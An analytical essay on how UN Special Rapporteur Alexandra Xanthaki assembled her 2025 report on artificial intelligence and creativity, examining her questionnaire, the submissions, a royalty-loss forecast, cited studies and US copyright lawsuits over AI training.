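# How Alexandra Xanthaki prepared the 2025 UN report on artificial intelligence and creativity

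## The cultural rights mandate and the call for contributions

*Artificial intelligence and creativity* (document A/80/278) is a report to the United Nations General Assembly, dated 30 July 2025, by Alexandra Xanthaki, the UN's Special Rapporteur in the field of cultural rights. Xanthaki examines how artificial intelligence (AI) affects these rights, which are the rights to take part in cultural life, to create freely and to have one's interests as an author protected. She prepared the report from a public questionnaire, which drew 86 responses, and from consultations, UN documents, studies and court cases. She worked from an office with a broad remit and very little power, and the conclusions her material can support depend a good deal on how she gathered it.

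### What a Special Rapporteur can do

A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert appointed by the Human Rights Council, the UN's main intergovernmental body for human rights, to report on one subject or country. The work is unpaid, and the post can be held for at most six years. Candidates apply in writing, and five ambassadors, one nominated by each of the UN's regional groups, interview a shortlist. The Council's president then proposes a candidate, whom the Council must approve (Samoa Ombudsman, 2022). The post and its tasks are together called a mandate. At the end of 2024 there were 60 mandates, 46 on themes and 14 on countries, according to the United Nations' *Activities of special rapporteurs, independent experts and working groups* (2025).

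A Special Rapporteur writes reports, sends letters to governments about alleged violations, and visits countries that agree to receive her, but none of this is binding. All mandate holders together sent 665 letters in 2024, and the rate of substantive replies was about 47 per cent. Sixteen states had never accepted a request for a visit.

Xanthaki's own year was similar. In *Digitalization of cultural heritage*, Xanthaki (2025) counts 74 letters that she led or joined, sent to 29 countries and 37 other recipients, including private companies. She visited Chile and Laos. France had not answered her renewed complaint about bans on the hijab in sport. The office therefore works by publicity and persuasion. The letters become public after 60 days at most, and the reports give her a hearing at the UN, but a government can ignore her evidence if it finds it thin or merely inconvenient.

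### Three holders since 2009

Some governments and civil society groups at first doubted that the UN needed an expert on cultural rights, because they thought culture was a matter for UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. Others feared that people would invoke cultural rights to defend customs that violate human rights, as Karima Bennoune, the mandate's second holder, recalled in the United Nations' *Cultural rights* (2019). Of the 17 responses that OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, had received when it reported on the idea, 15 favoured creating the post.

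The UN Human Rights Council created the mandate on 26 March 2009 with resolution 10/23, *Independent expert in the field of cultural rights*. The expert's tasks included identifying best practices in protecting cultural rights and possible obstacles to those rights, and both topics appear again in the 2025 questionnaire. Farida Shaheed was the first to hold the mandate, and the Council changed the title to Special Rapporteur in 2012. Bennoune, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, took over in 2015, and Xanthaki, a law professor at Brunel University in London, followed in October 2021.

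The formal basis for the AI report is resolution 55/5. The Council adopted it without a vote on 3 April 2024, renewing the mandate for three years on its 2009 terms, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Adopts 14 Texts, Extends Mandates on South Sudan* (2024). Nothing in UN Geneva's summary of the resolution concerns AI, so Xanthaki appears to have chosen the subject herself.

In an earlier renewal of the mandate, *Mandate of the Special Rapporteur in the field of cultural rights* (2018), the UN Human Rights Council asked for regular reports to both itself and the General Assembly. In practice, each body gets one report a year. In 2025, the Council received a report on digitalized heritage in March, and the Assembly received the one on AI for discussion in its Third Committee, which deals with human rights.

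Two thematic reports a year is a lot for an unpaid expert with a university job. Bennoune wrote in the United Nations review of 2019 that she in effect had two full-time jobs, with one full-time member of staff at OHCHR and part-time help from another. The UN was still short of money in 2024, and on the afternoon the Council renewed the mandate, it also postponed some of its other activities for that reason.

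### Article 15 and its conflicts

The legal basis for the work is a treaty that the United Nations adopted in 1966, the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*. It has been in force since 1976 and had 169 states parties by the time of Bennoune's review. Its article 15 deals with culture and science. The article contains several guarantees, and the differences between them matter for AI.

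Its first paragraph covers everyone's right to take part in cultural life, the right to benefit from scientific progress, and the right of authors to protection of their "moral and material interests" in what they produce. Moral interests include getting credit for a work and being able to object when someone distorts it. Material interests are mainly about income. The freedom to create is in the third paragraph, which requires states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research and creative activity". A novelist takes part in cultural life when she reads other people's books, relies on the freedom to create when she writes without a censor, and uses her rights as an author when she claims credit and payment.

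The same guarantees can also bring people into conflict, because broader copyright leaves fewer works that others can copy, adapt or teach with. Shaheed had warned in earlier reports that so much knowledge could become private property that people would lose opportunities to take part in cultural life. Xanthaki gives an example in the heritage report. An old work may be in the public domain, free for anyone to use, while a digital reproduction of it can attract a new copyright that lasts for the life of the reproduction's author plus at least 50 years. The community that the work came from may then need permission to use images of its own heritage, and if nobody can find the copyright owner, the images may remain unavailable.

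Copyright therefore differs from the human right of authors. Xanthaki, following Shaheed, treats the human right as a standard for judging copyright law, and holds that it requires more than copyright in some ways and less in others. Any person or company that owns a copyright, such as a publisher or a film studio, is a rights holder, whereas article 15 protects the author. Copyright also expires, which leaves a community without legal protection for its centuries-old songs or designs.

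AI intensifies the conflict between authors' interests and those of the public. Developers train generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or music, on large numbers of existing works. Writers can object to this by appealing to their interests as authors. But people also make things with these systems, and Xanthaki accepts in the AI report that they can help people take part in cultural life. Requiring permission for every copy would strengthen writers' position but might leave everyone else with a worse tool.

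Lawmakers can limit the use of protected works in several ways. A text and data mining exception lets others copy works for computer analysis without permission. An opt-out rule lets developers train on a work unless its owner objects, while an opt-in rule requires the owner's agreement first. Article 15 does not specify which of these a state should choose.

### From heritage to AI

Xanthaki came to AI through her work on museums and archives. Her March 2025 heritage report (A/HRC/58/60) covers digitalization broadly, from scans and three-dimensional models to virtual reality and some machine learning. Her main claim is that digitalization is not neutral, because somebody decides what to digitalize, how to describe it and who may see it. In her view, these decisions are too often made by state bodies, outside experts or technology companies. She wants the first say to go to "source communities",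 the people who regard themselves as custodians or owners of a piece of heritage and keep it alive. Her "cultural rights approach" also includes non-discrimination, a fair share of the benefits, real participation, respect for cultural diversity, and decisions that people can revisit and hold someone accountable for.

Only a few paragraphs discuss AI, but they outline much of the later argument. Xanthaki worries that systems from a handful of technology hubs will impose those hubs' values on rural, traditional or Indigenous communities. She notes that developers often train AI on digitized cultural content, and says that communities should decide about data sets of their own heritage. She also writes that AI-generated material will widen the gap between languages and is expected to make up as much as 80 per cent of online content, a figure for which she gives no source.

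She took these worries to the Council on 6 March 2025. According to *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur in the Field of Cultural Rights* (2025), by the Geneva human rights centre GCHRAGD, she said AI could make cultures more alike and preserve biases, and complained that there had been no real progress in getting the World Intellectual Property Organization to take cultural rights into account. She had therefore already stated some views publicly when she asked for contributions on AI and creativity that spring. That was proper for an expert in her role, but knowing her views helps in reading the questions she asked.

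### The call

The text of OHCHR's *Call For Inputs* (2025) survives in a copy that NORRAG, an education network, posted on 1 April 2025. The deadline was 5 May, just under five weeks later. Xanthaki addressed the questionnaire to states, UN agencies, national human rights institutions, academics, cultural workers and practitioners, and civil society organizations. The list does not include technology companies, but the rules did not bar them from contributing.

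The call has eight questions, the first three under "General" and the rest under "Policies and Practices". Shortened, and numbered straight through, they are:

1. What are the main challenges that AI poses to human creativity, in the arts and beyond?
2. How do we understand creativity?
3. Can AI-generated products be "originals", with what consequences, and what is artistic integrity where AI is in use?
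4. Which measures protect human creativity from the threats of AI, and which would do it best?
5. What are good practices for promoting human creativity through AI?
6. Does education, including artistic education, cover AI tools, and should it?
7. How does the law protect artists and other creators when AI uses their content, and what rights do authors have in AI-generated work?
8. How do people disclose that content is AI-generated, and how should they?

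Here, "AI-generated" describes a work that an AI system makes wholly or mainly by itself, and "AI-assisted" describes one that a person makes using AI as a tool. The call defines neither term, so respondents have to decide how to distinguish them when answering the questions on originality, authors' rights and disclosure.

The call gives slightly inconsistent rules for submissions. It limits responses to 3,000 words in one place, with annexes where necessary, and to 2,000 further down. It asks for a Word document and then accepts PDFs as well. The difference in word limits may not matter much, but it is a reason not to read anything into the length of a submission, since some respondents may have noticed only the lower limit.

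Respondents could write in English, French or Spanish. The finished report came out in all six official UN languages, according to NORRAG's *Latest Report of Special Rapporteur in the Field of Cultural Rights* (2025). Although the report was concerned with linguistic diversity, people who work in Arabic, Chinese or Russian had to contribute in another language.

OHCHR promised to post every submission on its website. This is a strength, because anyone can compare what respondents wrote with what Xanthaki made of it. But it also meant that everyone answered in public, and the call mentions no confidential route for, say, an illustrator with a complaint about a current client. The same passage says the submissions would inform "the research of the consultant" as well as the report. The call does not name the consultant or describe the research. Outside help is no surprise given the staffing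 that Bennoune described, but it means that someone besides Xanthaki probably did part of the reading and selecting.

### What the questions could collect

The call's wording leans towards the harms of AI. One question asks for the main challenges that AI poses to creativity, so a respondent who thinks there are few, or that AI helps more than it hurts, has to dispute its premise before answering. The question about protective measures goes further and takes the "threats" as given. Only the question about good practices plainly invites favourable evidence, and it asks for examples, not an overall judgement. The background text leans the same way, mentioning struggling artists and ethical questions that "remain unasked and widely unanswered", although Xanthaki does write there of "both opportunities and challenges".

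In her defence, the Council told her to look for both obstacles and best practices, and she asked about both. People also approached the questionnaire differently. NEMO's *Call for contributions* passed the invitation on to a network of European museums, and its summary of the key issues mentions transparency, diversity and the recognition of creators but doesn't use the word "threats". The questionnaire is a reasonable way to find out what can go wrong, but it is poorly suited to judging whether AI does creativity more harm than good.

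The call also omits a conflict within article 15 that Xanthaki had set out in the heritage report. Its question on law is about the rights of artists, creators and authors, and no question covers how expanding those rights would affect everyone else's access to culture. A library or a researcher could raise this only unprompted.

Open questions like these are good for collecting particulars, such as a law that works badly, a musician's experience with a platform, or an argument that the drafters had not thought of. A reader can check each of these separately, and one well-documented case is enough to show that something happens. The responses cannot show how often it happens, because respondents chose themselves, could skip any question, and each counted as one response, whether they were a single artist or a federation with thousands of members. The Society of Audiovisual Authors (SAA),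 a European body for film and television authors, notes in SAA's *OHCHR contributions on AI and creativity* (2025) that it skipped some of the questions.

The UN had faced this difficulty at the start of the mandate, when OHCHR found the 17 responses of 2009 so varied in approach that it could draw only "some very general conclusions" from them. With 86 responses, the variety is likely to be greater, and counting answers does not solve the problem. If seventy respondents had named a threat to creativity, the figure would mostly reflect the fact that the question asked for one.

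## What the submissions argued and what the report took from them

In the footnotes of the AI report, Xanthaki cites 38 of the 86 responses (44 per cent). Fifteen of the 38 came from individuals or small teams, ten from research groups, non-governmental organizations and studios, and eight from bodies that represent creators, translators, publishers or the wider cultural sector. The other five came from public bodies: the governments of Saudi Arabia and Brazil, the human rights institutions of Côte d'Ivoire and Guatemala, and Mali's copyright office.

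Of the 38 respondents, 27 appear in only one footnote each. Saudi Arabia appears in five, more than any other respondent, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, appears in four. None of the respondents is a major AI developer, though Xanthaki names OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the report as companies with too much control over culture.

The count can't show who answered the call, or why 48 responses went uncited. Two submissions may make the same point, and Xanthaki could have learned from a text without quoting it. Respondents also had no claim to a citation. The UN Human Rights Office's *Call for inputs on assessing the implementation of cultural rights* (2026), written for a later report by Xanthaki, states only that submissions "may be referenced".

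Some of the uncited contributions are public, however, including those of the big film studios, a group of documentary makers and a human rights organization concerned with Myanmar. Crock, Issa and colleagues (2025) also wrote a report for Xanthaki, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Creative Fields and Artistic Protections*, which she does not cite. American University posted it only in July, so it may have reached her too late.

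### Who defines creativity

Xanthaki takes most of her definition of creativity from Saudi Arabia, which defines it as the capacity to produce original and meaningful works. Saudi Arabia argues that human creativity has a "subjective depth" and a capacity for empathy and ethical judgement that machine output lacks, and that people draw on intuition, memory and emotion in ways that no algorithm, however advanced, can replicate. Xanthaki also adopts its call for a clear line between human-driven and "purely synthetic" content.

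It is a little strange that a government supplied the definition of creativity in a report about the freedom to create. The bigger problem is that the definition requires consciousness and emotion, so an AI system without them can't be creative whatever it produces. Xanthaki accordingly writes that purely synthetic material is not creative "even when the quality is very good". Philosophers can defend that position, but no evidence about the quality of AI-generated work could count against it.

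Miltner, Moruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *BRAID Researchers’ Response to the call for contributions on artificial intelligence*, ask separately whether a product is creative and whether a process is, two questions that the Saudi definition combines. The six researchers belong to Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), a British programme that brings the arts and humanities into work on responsible AI. They judge a product by the philosopher Margaret Boden's test of whether it is "new, surprising and valuable", which an AI output could in principle pass. To judge a process, they add intention as a criterion. They argue that a painter can explain what she was trying to do with a brush stroke but an AI system cannot, because its choices don't express any relation to its own world. Their conclusion is fairly close to Saudi Arabia's, but they set out their reasoning in steps that a reader can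 dispute individually.

### AI-generated and AI-assisted work

Respondents with different interests agree that a work made wholly by an AI system is not original. The Motion Picture Association (2025), whose members include Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros., writes that such works "are not truly creative originals". The Society of Audiovisual Authors, whose members manage rights for more than 174,000 European screenwriters and directors, expresses the same view in its *OHCHR Call for contributions on artificial intelligence and creativity* (2025).

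The society gives two reasons. One is that developers trained their systems on protected works without permission, so the output is only the sum of what they took. The other is that copyright depends on human creative choices, and most countries would have to rewrite their laws to protect anything else.

The first reason doesn't fit the society's position very well, because the society accepts AI-assisted works, and their authors may be using models trained on the same unlicensed material. The objection also wouldn't apply to a developer who had paid for every work in the training data. The argument from human choice is stronger, and the studios rely on it too.

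It also explains why both organizations are comfortable with AI assistance. The Society of Audiovisual Authors says that "the machine can make proposals, but the author makes the decisions", and film-makers have used AI for years in visual effects and post-production. The Motion Picture Association goes further and treats AI as another in a series of film technologies that includes synchronized sound, colour and motion capture. Its best example is rotoscoping, in which artists alter a shot frame by frame so that live action and computer images line up. AI tools now do part of that work, which the association says leaves artists more time for creative work.

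It is harder to say where assistance ends. The studios count any drawing a person feeds into the system, her directions, and her later changes to the result as her contribution. Miltner and colleagues doubt that written prompts alone give a creator much control. They quote the US Copyright Office, which protects an AI output only where a human author has determined "sufficient expressive elements". British law has a looser rule for computer-generated works, which treats whoever made the arrangements for creating the work as its author. The researchers pass on a recommendation to repeal that rule. An illustrator who types one sentence and keeps the first picture has probably authored very little. If she starts from her own sketch and repaints half of the result, she has authored a good deal, and the difficult disputes will be about cases in between.

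Xanthaki doesn't say where the line between AI-generated and AI-assisted work should fall. At one point she calls AI "a creative tool", following a submission by Christian Steinau and two co-authors. But she also writes that using AI tools for creative functions challenges the integrity of human expression and amounts to a "delegation of thought", a phrase from a submission by Michele Pasquale. This is harsher than the position of SAA, a lobby for authors, which told her that assisted work was "less challenging". SAA puts the distinction between generated and assisted work first in its summary of its submission, but Xanthaki cites the society twice, both times for other points.

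### Whether copyright is enough

The studios and the screenwriters both want developers to respect copyright, but they differ on how much has to change. The Motion Picture Association calls copyright law "key to protecting human creativity" and asks for licences "where appropriate", safeguards against infringing outputs, and public records of training data. It does not say when a licence would be inappropriate, perhaps deliberately, since its members own films and also want good AI tools.

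The Society of Audiovisual Authors thinks that the legal protections its members already have do not work in practice. In the European Union (EU), the 2019 copyright directive lets companies mine lawfully accessible works unless the rights holder opts out, and the society objects that the EU's AI Act of 2024 extended this exception to AI training. It writes that rights holders have gained nothing from the opt-out because developers neither disclose which works they used nor negotiate. It wants legislators to guarantee payment and introduce collective licensing, in which one organization licenses the works of many authors at once. The society's members are such organizations, so they know the business and would also run the scheme.

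The Writers' Guild of Great Britain, a trade union, is on the same side. Xanthaki cites its warning that creators may stop sharing work for fear of unauthorized use. She also cites the Guild, the Turing Institute and the studio Domestic Data Streamers for two possible remedies: harmonized standards and a compensation fund paid for by a tax on large AI platforms. One footnote covers all three respondents and both remedies, so readers have to open the submissions to learn who proposed what.

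In an earlier survey, 65 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce their income from writing, but the Guild's policy statement that followed also discussed how AI could benefit writers, according to Publishers Weekly's *Writers' Guild of Great Britain Publishes Report on AI*. Advanced Television's *WGGB welcomes government report on copyright, AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the union welcomed the British government's retreat from its original preference for a copyright exception with an opt-out.

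Performers have a different problem, because copyright protects works and a face or a voice is not a work. Equity, the British performers' union, told Xanthaki that one-off payments often fail to reflect that a company may use an actor's likeness "forever and on thousands of different projects". She also cites the International Federation of Actors on its members' negotiations over digital replicas. Equity wants personality rights, which would let people control and license their own voice and image, as described in Morning Star's *Creatives need a ‘regime of personality rights’ to protect them against AI*. It wants these rights in addition to copyright. In Queen Mary University of London's *Action needed to protect our creative future*, Equity's head of policy, Tom Peters, also calls on the government to enforce Britain's existing copyright law.

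Three submissions described creators whom copyright law protects poorly or who can't enforce their rights. Brazil told Xanthaki that creators who are poor or live in the Global South suffer more from AI and have less legal protection. Researchers at an Indian centre for cyber law pointed out that Indian copyright law gives only "very superficial protection" to traditional art, partly because it belongs to a community. Human Rights Myanmar's *Risks of creative AI in Myanmar* argues that a local artist may have a claim under national law but has no practical way to pursue it against AI companies, most of which are based abroad.

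Miltner and colleagues conclude that copyright is too narrow a frame because it can leave out the interests of some communities and Indigenous groups. They also raise a worry on behalf of researchers, museums and archives. In an earlier response to a British government consultation, BRAID researchers had expressed concerns about a plan to let companies mine protected works unless owners opted out, but had also stressed the importance of an exception for AI-driven research. A historian might need a computer to search thousands of letters that are still in copyright and whose owners nobody can trace. If she had to get permission for each one, the project would stop. Xanthaki quotes the EU's exception for scientific research and later tells states to adopt an opt-in model for the internet, but she doesn't say whether the exception should remain.

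### Consent, satire and hostile governments

*Submission to Call for Contributions* (2025), by WITNESS, the Co-Creation Studio at MIT and the Archival Producers Alliance, is also mainly about consent. WITNESS helps people use video to expose human rights abuses, the studio studies collaborative media, and the alliance represents around 500 people who find archive material for documentaries. They want people to be able to withdraw their consent, and they want labels that explain how and why someone used AI. Their most specific evidence comes from a 2024 round table of audiovisual archivists, where participants said that people had passed off synthetic material as authentic and that members of the public had begun to doubt genuine records.

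The partners nevertheless make an exception for political satire, which they would judge by its intent, its target and who holds power over whom. They also fear that automated moderation will delete satire along with abusive content. A strict consent rule would be awkward to apply to one of their examples of good practice, a 2022 video in which the rapper Kendrick Lamar takes on the faces of O.J. Simpson, Kobe Bryant and others to comment on fame and legacy. Bryant had died two years earlier, so he could not have been asked for consent.

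The Motion Picture Association wants any law on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people) to leave room for film-makers and news organizations. It would protect uses that are "legitimate and creative", a test that would cover a large studio as readily as an individual satirist. WITNESS and its partners would instead consider who is mocking whom. Xanthaki wants states to regulate synthetic replicas of artists but does not discuss satire.

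A more serious omission is Human Rights Myanmar's warning that some states cannot be trusted to regulate AI in the public interest. Xanthaki aims to ensure that "public authorities have control over the future of AI", so that they can regulate it and answer for its effects. By the group's account, this would be dangerous in Myanmar, where the military uses AI to censor the internet and facial recognition cameras have helped it identify and imprison creative people who protested anonymously. The group wants international human rights bodies and civil society involved in any rules.

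The same group sees real uses for AI in Myanmar, such as preserving endangered Chin oral stories and translating Rohingya and Shan song lyrics into Burmese, so it does not object to the technology itself. Xanthaki acknowledges that AI can aid censorship and recommends independent oversight, but she gives the main duties to states and does not explain what should happen where the government is the threat.

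### What happened to the words

Some passages in the report follow submissions closely. The Society of Audiovisual Authors wrote that AI companies "do not want to enter into licensing agreements" and are not open about the works they train on. In paragraph 22, Xanthaki repeats this almost word for word, without quotation marks, and adds "Clearly" at the start. The next sentence, on the "total lack of communication" between companies and rights holders, has both quotation marks and a footnote to the society. She may have intended the footnote to cover both sentences, but the first looks like her own finding.

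That matters because the claim is a complaint by one side in a negotiation. The society gives no figures on how often developers refused or ignored its members. The claim is also too broad. Another submission that Xanthaki cites, by Miltner and colleagues, mentions Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI companies whose training data is properly licensed, and a music company that pays artists for helping to build its models, though such firms may well be rare.

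The same BRAID submission says that generative models "remain fundamentally designed to reproduce statistically average patterns" and so reinforce common styles, and credits the sentence to an *MIT Technology Review* article about AI and music. Paragraph 25 of Xanthaki's report repeats the sentence with a slightly changed opening and no footnote, so readers can't tell that this sweeping technical claim comes from a magazine article.

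Xanthaki also hedged less than the researchers did. Miltner and colleagues wrote that growing use of these models "risks leading to" more uniform content, while Xanthaki states as fact that AI "restricts cultural diversity". In the same paragraph, the researchers cite a 2024 article in *Science Advances* whose title describes a more mixed result, that generative AI "enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content". The report makes a point similar to the second half of that finding but not the first.

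In discussing AI systems that subtitle, dub or translate cultural works, Xanthaki quotes the International Federation of Translators on the importance of body language and non-verbal communication. But the quotation is about interpreting, where someone translates speech for people who are talking to each other. The Czech Association of Interpreters and Translators similarly argues that a machine cannot bear legal responsibility as a licensed interpreter does. This is a good argument for courtrooms and hospitals, but it is weaker for subtitled comedies. Xanthaki cites no test of whether machine translation can handle irony and nuance.

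The report leaves out most of the positive examples in the submissions. Miltner and colleagues name about a dozen artists and projects that use AI well. For example, Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst made an AI "digital twin" called Holly+, Jake Elwes uses AI to expose its biases, and Amelia Winger-Bearskin, an artist from the Seneca-Cayuga Nation of Oklahoma, works with it on subjects such as climate justice. None of them is in the report, although Xanthaki had asked for good practices. She does quote the same submission on the pressure to use AI "at all costs".

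Xanthaki credits AI with some benefits. In paragraph 2 she writes that AI tools offer "amazing support for creative solutions", and in paragraph 43 that recommendation algorithms helped Billie Eilish and Lil Nas X find an audience. She also praises a project that revives Indigenous languages with the communities' agreement. In both examples, AI helps people find or preserve culture, but the report names no artist who makes art with it.

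The studios' argument would also have belonged in that gap. Xanthaki never cites the Motion Picture Association, but she answers its main point, which many others also make, that AI frees artists from dull work. She replies that "mindless, repetitive actions" are often part of creating, as when an artisan cleans and cares for her tools. This may be true of the artisan, but it is less obvious for someone who has spent a month correcting film frames by hand, and neither side offers evidence of what such people prefer. The studios mention artists' "enthusiasm" without a source, and they have a financial interest in faster production.

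## The consultations, studies and court cases behind the report

Anyone can open and check the submissions. The rest of Xanthaki's evidence is harder to check, and some of it doesn't support what she wrote.

### The consultations

In paragraph 6, Xanthaki writes that she consulted civil society, academia and "multi-stakeholder initiatives". She doesn't give dates, names or the number of participants. None of her footnotes cites a meeting, so readers can't trace any statement in the report to what a participant told her.

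Other UN experts don't necessarily give much more detail about their consultations. Cecilia Bailliet, the UN's Independent Expert on human rights and international solidarity, writes in *Artificial intelligence and international solidarity* (2024) that she asked states, civil society organizations, companies and academics for contributions, and that she held a civil society consultation in July 2024. She names no participants either. Her report is dated 17 July, so the consultation took place a couple of weeks earlier at most, too late for participants to have much say in the outline.

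Nobody outside Xanthaki's team can tell whether she held long discussions before she drafted the questionnaire or made a few calls in June, so the consultations are weak evidence.

### The forecast of a 24 per cent loss

Xanthaki writes that creators could lose "nearly a quarter of their income" within a few years. She takes the figure from PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI in Music, and Audiovisual* (2024), a forecast that the consultancy made for CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for authors and composers.

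For music, the consultants started from the €11.8 billion that the societies collected in 2023. They used past growth and market trends to forecast that the total would reach €15.8 billion in 2028 if generative AI had no effect. They then estimated what share of each kind of royalty AI-generated music would take away, and multiplied those shares by the forecast royalties.

| Source of royalties | Collected in 2023 (€bn) | 2028 without AI (€bn) | Share lost to AI | Loss in 2028 (€bn) |
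|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 4.5 | 6.9 | 30% | 2.0 |
| TV and radio | 3.4 | 3.5 | 22% | 0.7 |
| Live and background | 3.1 | 4.2 | 21% | 0.8 |
| CD and video | 0.4 | 0.4 | 21% | 0.1 |
| Other | 0.3 | 0.7 | little or none | – |
| Total | 11.8 | 15.8 | 24% | 3.8 |

(The rounded figures don't add up exactly.)

In the forecast, the societies would collect €15.8 billion without AI and €3.8 billion less with it. The remaining €12 billion is slightly more than they collected in 2023. Total royalties would therefore rise by about 2% over five years, compared with about 34% without AI. A songwriter who reads Xanthaki's sentence will probably think, wrongly, that she is about to lose a quarter of her current royalties. Five years of stagnation would still be bad for songwriters, especially after inflation.

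Xanthaki does quote the consultants' more careful phrase, that the revenue is "at risk", later in the same sentence. Others made the same mistake. CISAC's press release for the study, *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024), warns that creators could lose much of their "current income", and the Society of Audiovisual Authors told her that CISAC had estimated a "revenue loss".

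The calculation depends on the percentages in the fourth column, which PMP Strategy derived from interviews and workshops with authors' societies and industry experts. Its consultants spoke to about 50 professionals in the summer of 2024, including people from streaming services and AI companies, and checked their assumptions with CISAC's team. Some of these assumptions are sensible, such as that live shows will remain human because audiences come to see a musician, and that the losses will fall on mood playlists, shop music and scores for low-budget television. But their assumption that AI-generated music will take 20 per cent of the revenue of traditional streaming platforms by 2028, up from about 1 per cent of the streaming market in 2023, is an informed guess, and they decline to guarantee their conclusions.

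CISAC also had an interest in the result, because it represents the people who stand to gain from stricter rules. Its director general, Gadi Oron, says in CISAC's press release that it ordered the study "to show the enormous value that copyright works bring to Gen AI companies". That interest doesn't make the number wrong, and the consultants published their method in enough detail for others to criticize it. Xanthaki calls the study "a recent study" in her text and names CISAC only in a footnote, as the author. She also writes that the study "highlighted" a "potential cannibalisation" of creators' revenue. Those words come from a page on which the consultants list the questions they were going to answer.

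PMP Strategy estimated that 21 per cent of film and television authors' revenue, or €4.5 billion, would be at risk in 2028. Unlike the figure for music, this one includes upfront payments and the effect of smaller budgets, as when a producer pays a screenwriter less because software does part of the work. Translators and adapters have the largest share of revenue at risk, at 56 per cent. Xanthaki uses none of these figures, although the one for translators would have suited her passage on languages.

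The forecast also fits badly with Xanthaki's claim, for which she gives no source, that quality "gradually and continuously falls" as new AI systems train on the output of older ones. The consultants expect AI music to keep improving, and they illustrate the trend in images with successive versions of the image generator Midjourney, which grew steadily more realistic between 2022 and 2023. The forecast and the claim could both be true, because bland music can displace good music if it costs nothing. Still, if she is right about quality, that is a reason to doubt her income figure.

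### What has happened to royalties since

The predicted loss has not yet appeared in total royalties. Music creators' royalties rose by 7.2 per cent in 2024 to €12.59 billion, according to Music Week's *CISAC*. That is more than the €12.4 billion PMP Strategy had expected for that year even without AI.

The 2025 figures overstate the growth in royalties. Schlinger (2026), in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*, reports a record €15.5 billion across all art forms, up 11.3 per cent. About 52 per cent of the increase came from a single new member, the American Mechanical Licensing Collective, whose money CISAC had not counted before. Without it, growth would have been a little over 5 per cent, close to the 6 per cent a year that the consultants had forecast for music in a world without AI. Royalties from television and radio fell by about 3 per cent.

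Losses among people who write background music might not show in these totals if streaming grew enough to offset them. The consultants also expected the damage to build up each year until 2028. The French streaming service Deezer receives more than 60,000 AI-generated tracks a day, according to KBC's *Key highlights from IFPI Global Music Report 2026*, but this figure doesn't show how many people listen to them or who loses money.

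The forecast has gained authority by repetition. In February 2026 UNESCO warned that music creators' revenues could fall by 24 per cent and audiovisual creators' by 21 per cent by 2028. UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* mentions no new measurement behind the figures. The figures in the UNESCO report, the UN expert's report and the lobby's submission almost certainly all come from the same 50 interviews, though someone who saw them in all three could easily think that each body had found them separately.

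### A survey and some experiments

Xanthaki cites a survey, reported in a submission by Equity, in which 73 per cent of British creative workers believed that AI was "changing the quality of work" in their industries. She does not give the number of respondents or the wording of the question. "Quality of work" could mean how good the films and books are or how pleasant the jobs are, and the change could be for the better. She places the figure after a remark about doubts over quality, so most readers will take it as a complaint, though some of the respondents may not have meant it as one.

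For her claim that dependence on AI leads to a loss of knowledge, skills and self-confidence, she relies on a submission and also cites what she calls research on "ChatGPT and cognitive decline". This is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They had 54 people write short essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool, and recorded their brains' electrical activity through the scalp. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and many could not quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished. Eighteen people returned for a last session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without help and those who had used no tool wrote with ChatGPT.

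The result is interesting, and the trouble with quoting one's own essay is a little alarming, but the result doesn't show decline. One would more or less expect a brain to do less while a machine does part of the task, and only the session with 18 people could reveal any after-effects. The researchers' own term is "cognitive debt". They also studied timed essays, which are fairly different from composing music or learning a craft.

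Xanthaki missed better evidence for another of her worries, that AI makes culture more uniform. It came from a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in *Science Advances*, which Miltner and colleagues had cited in their submission. Doshi and Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories, gave some of them story ideas from an AI model, and had 600 others judge the results. The judges found the stories with AI ideas more creative on average, and the less creative writers gained the most. But those stories were also more similar to one another than the stories written without AI ideas.

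This supports Xanthaki's fear about diversity and counts against her fear that AI weakens individual creativity, at least for eight-sentence stories. Miltner and colleagues also made little use of it. They cited it for their claim that AI models "regurgitate" existing content, which Doshi and Hauser didn't test.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, a 2025 experiment by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha, bears more directly on her concern about dominant cultures. In it, 118 people from India and the United States wrote about cultural topics with and without AI suggestions, and the suggestions pulled the Indian participants towards Western ways of writing. As evidence that AI pushes people towards mainstream opinion, Xanthaki instead cites a study by Daragh Murray and others of how surveillance affects people in Uganda and Zimbabwe.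 Surveillance may well make people conform, but that is weak evidence of how chatbots affect their writing.

### The lawsuits

Xanthaki explains that under American law, AI developers rely on "fair use", a defence that allows some copying without the owner's permission. She cites one February 2025 decision in which a court rejected the defence because the copying was commercial and not transformative.

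The case was *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write short summaries of points of law. Ross, a start-up, used those summaries to help train a competing search tool. The judge gave most weight to the harm to Thomson Reuters' market, and pointed out that Ross's system was not generative AI. Xanthaki leaves out that last point, although she has just described developers who train models on "billions of works (texts, images, music)". A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in September 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026).

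Xanthaki's report does not mention two rulings that did concern generative AI. On 23 June 2025 a federal judge in California decided that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Two days later another judge in the same court ruled for Meta against 13 authors, mainly because they had offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He added that such training would be unlawful in many circumstances. The report is dated 30 July and, according to a note on its cover, was submitted after the deadline "in order to reflect the most recent information".

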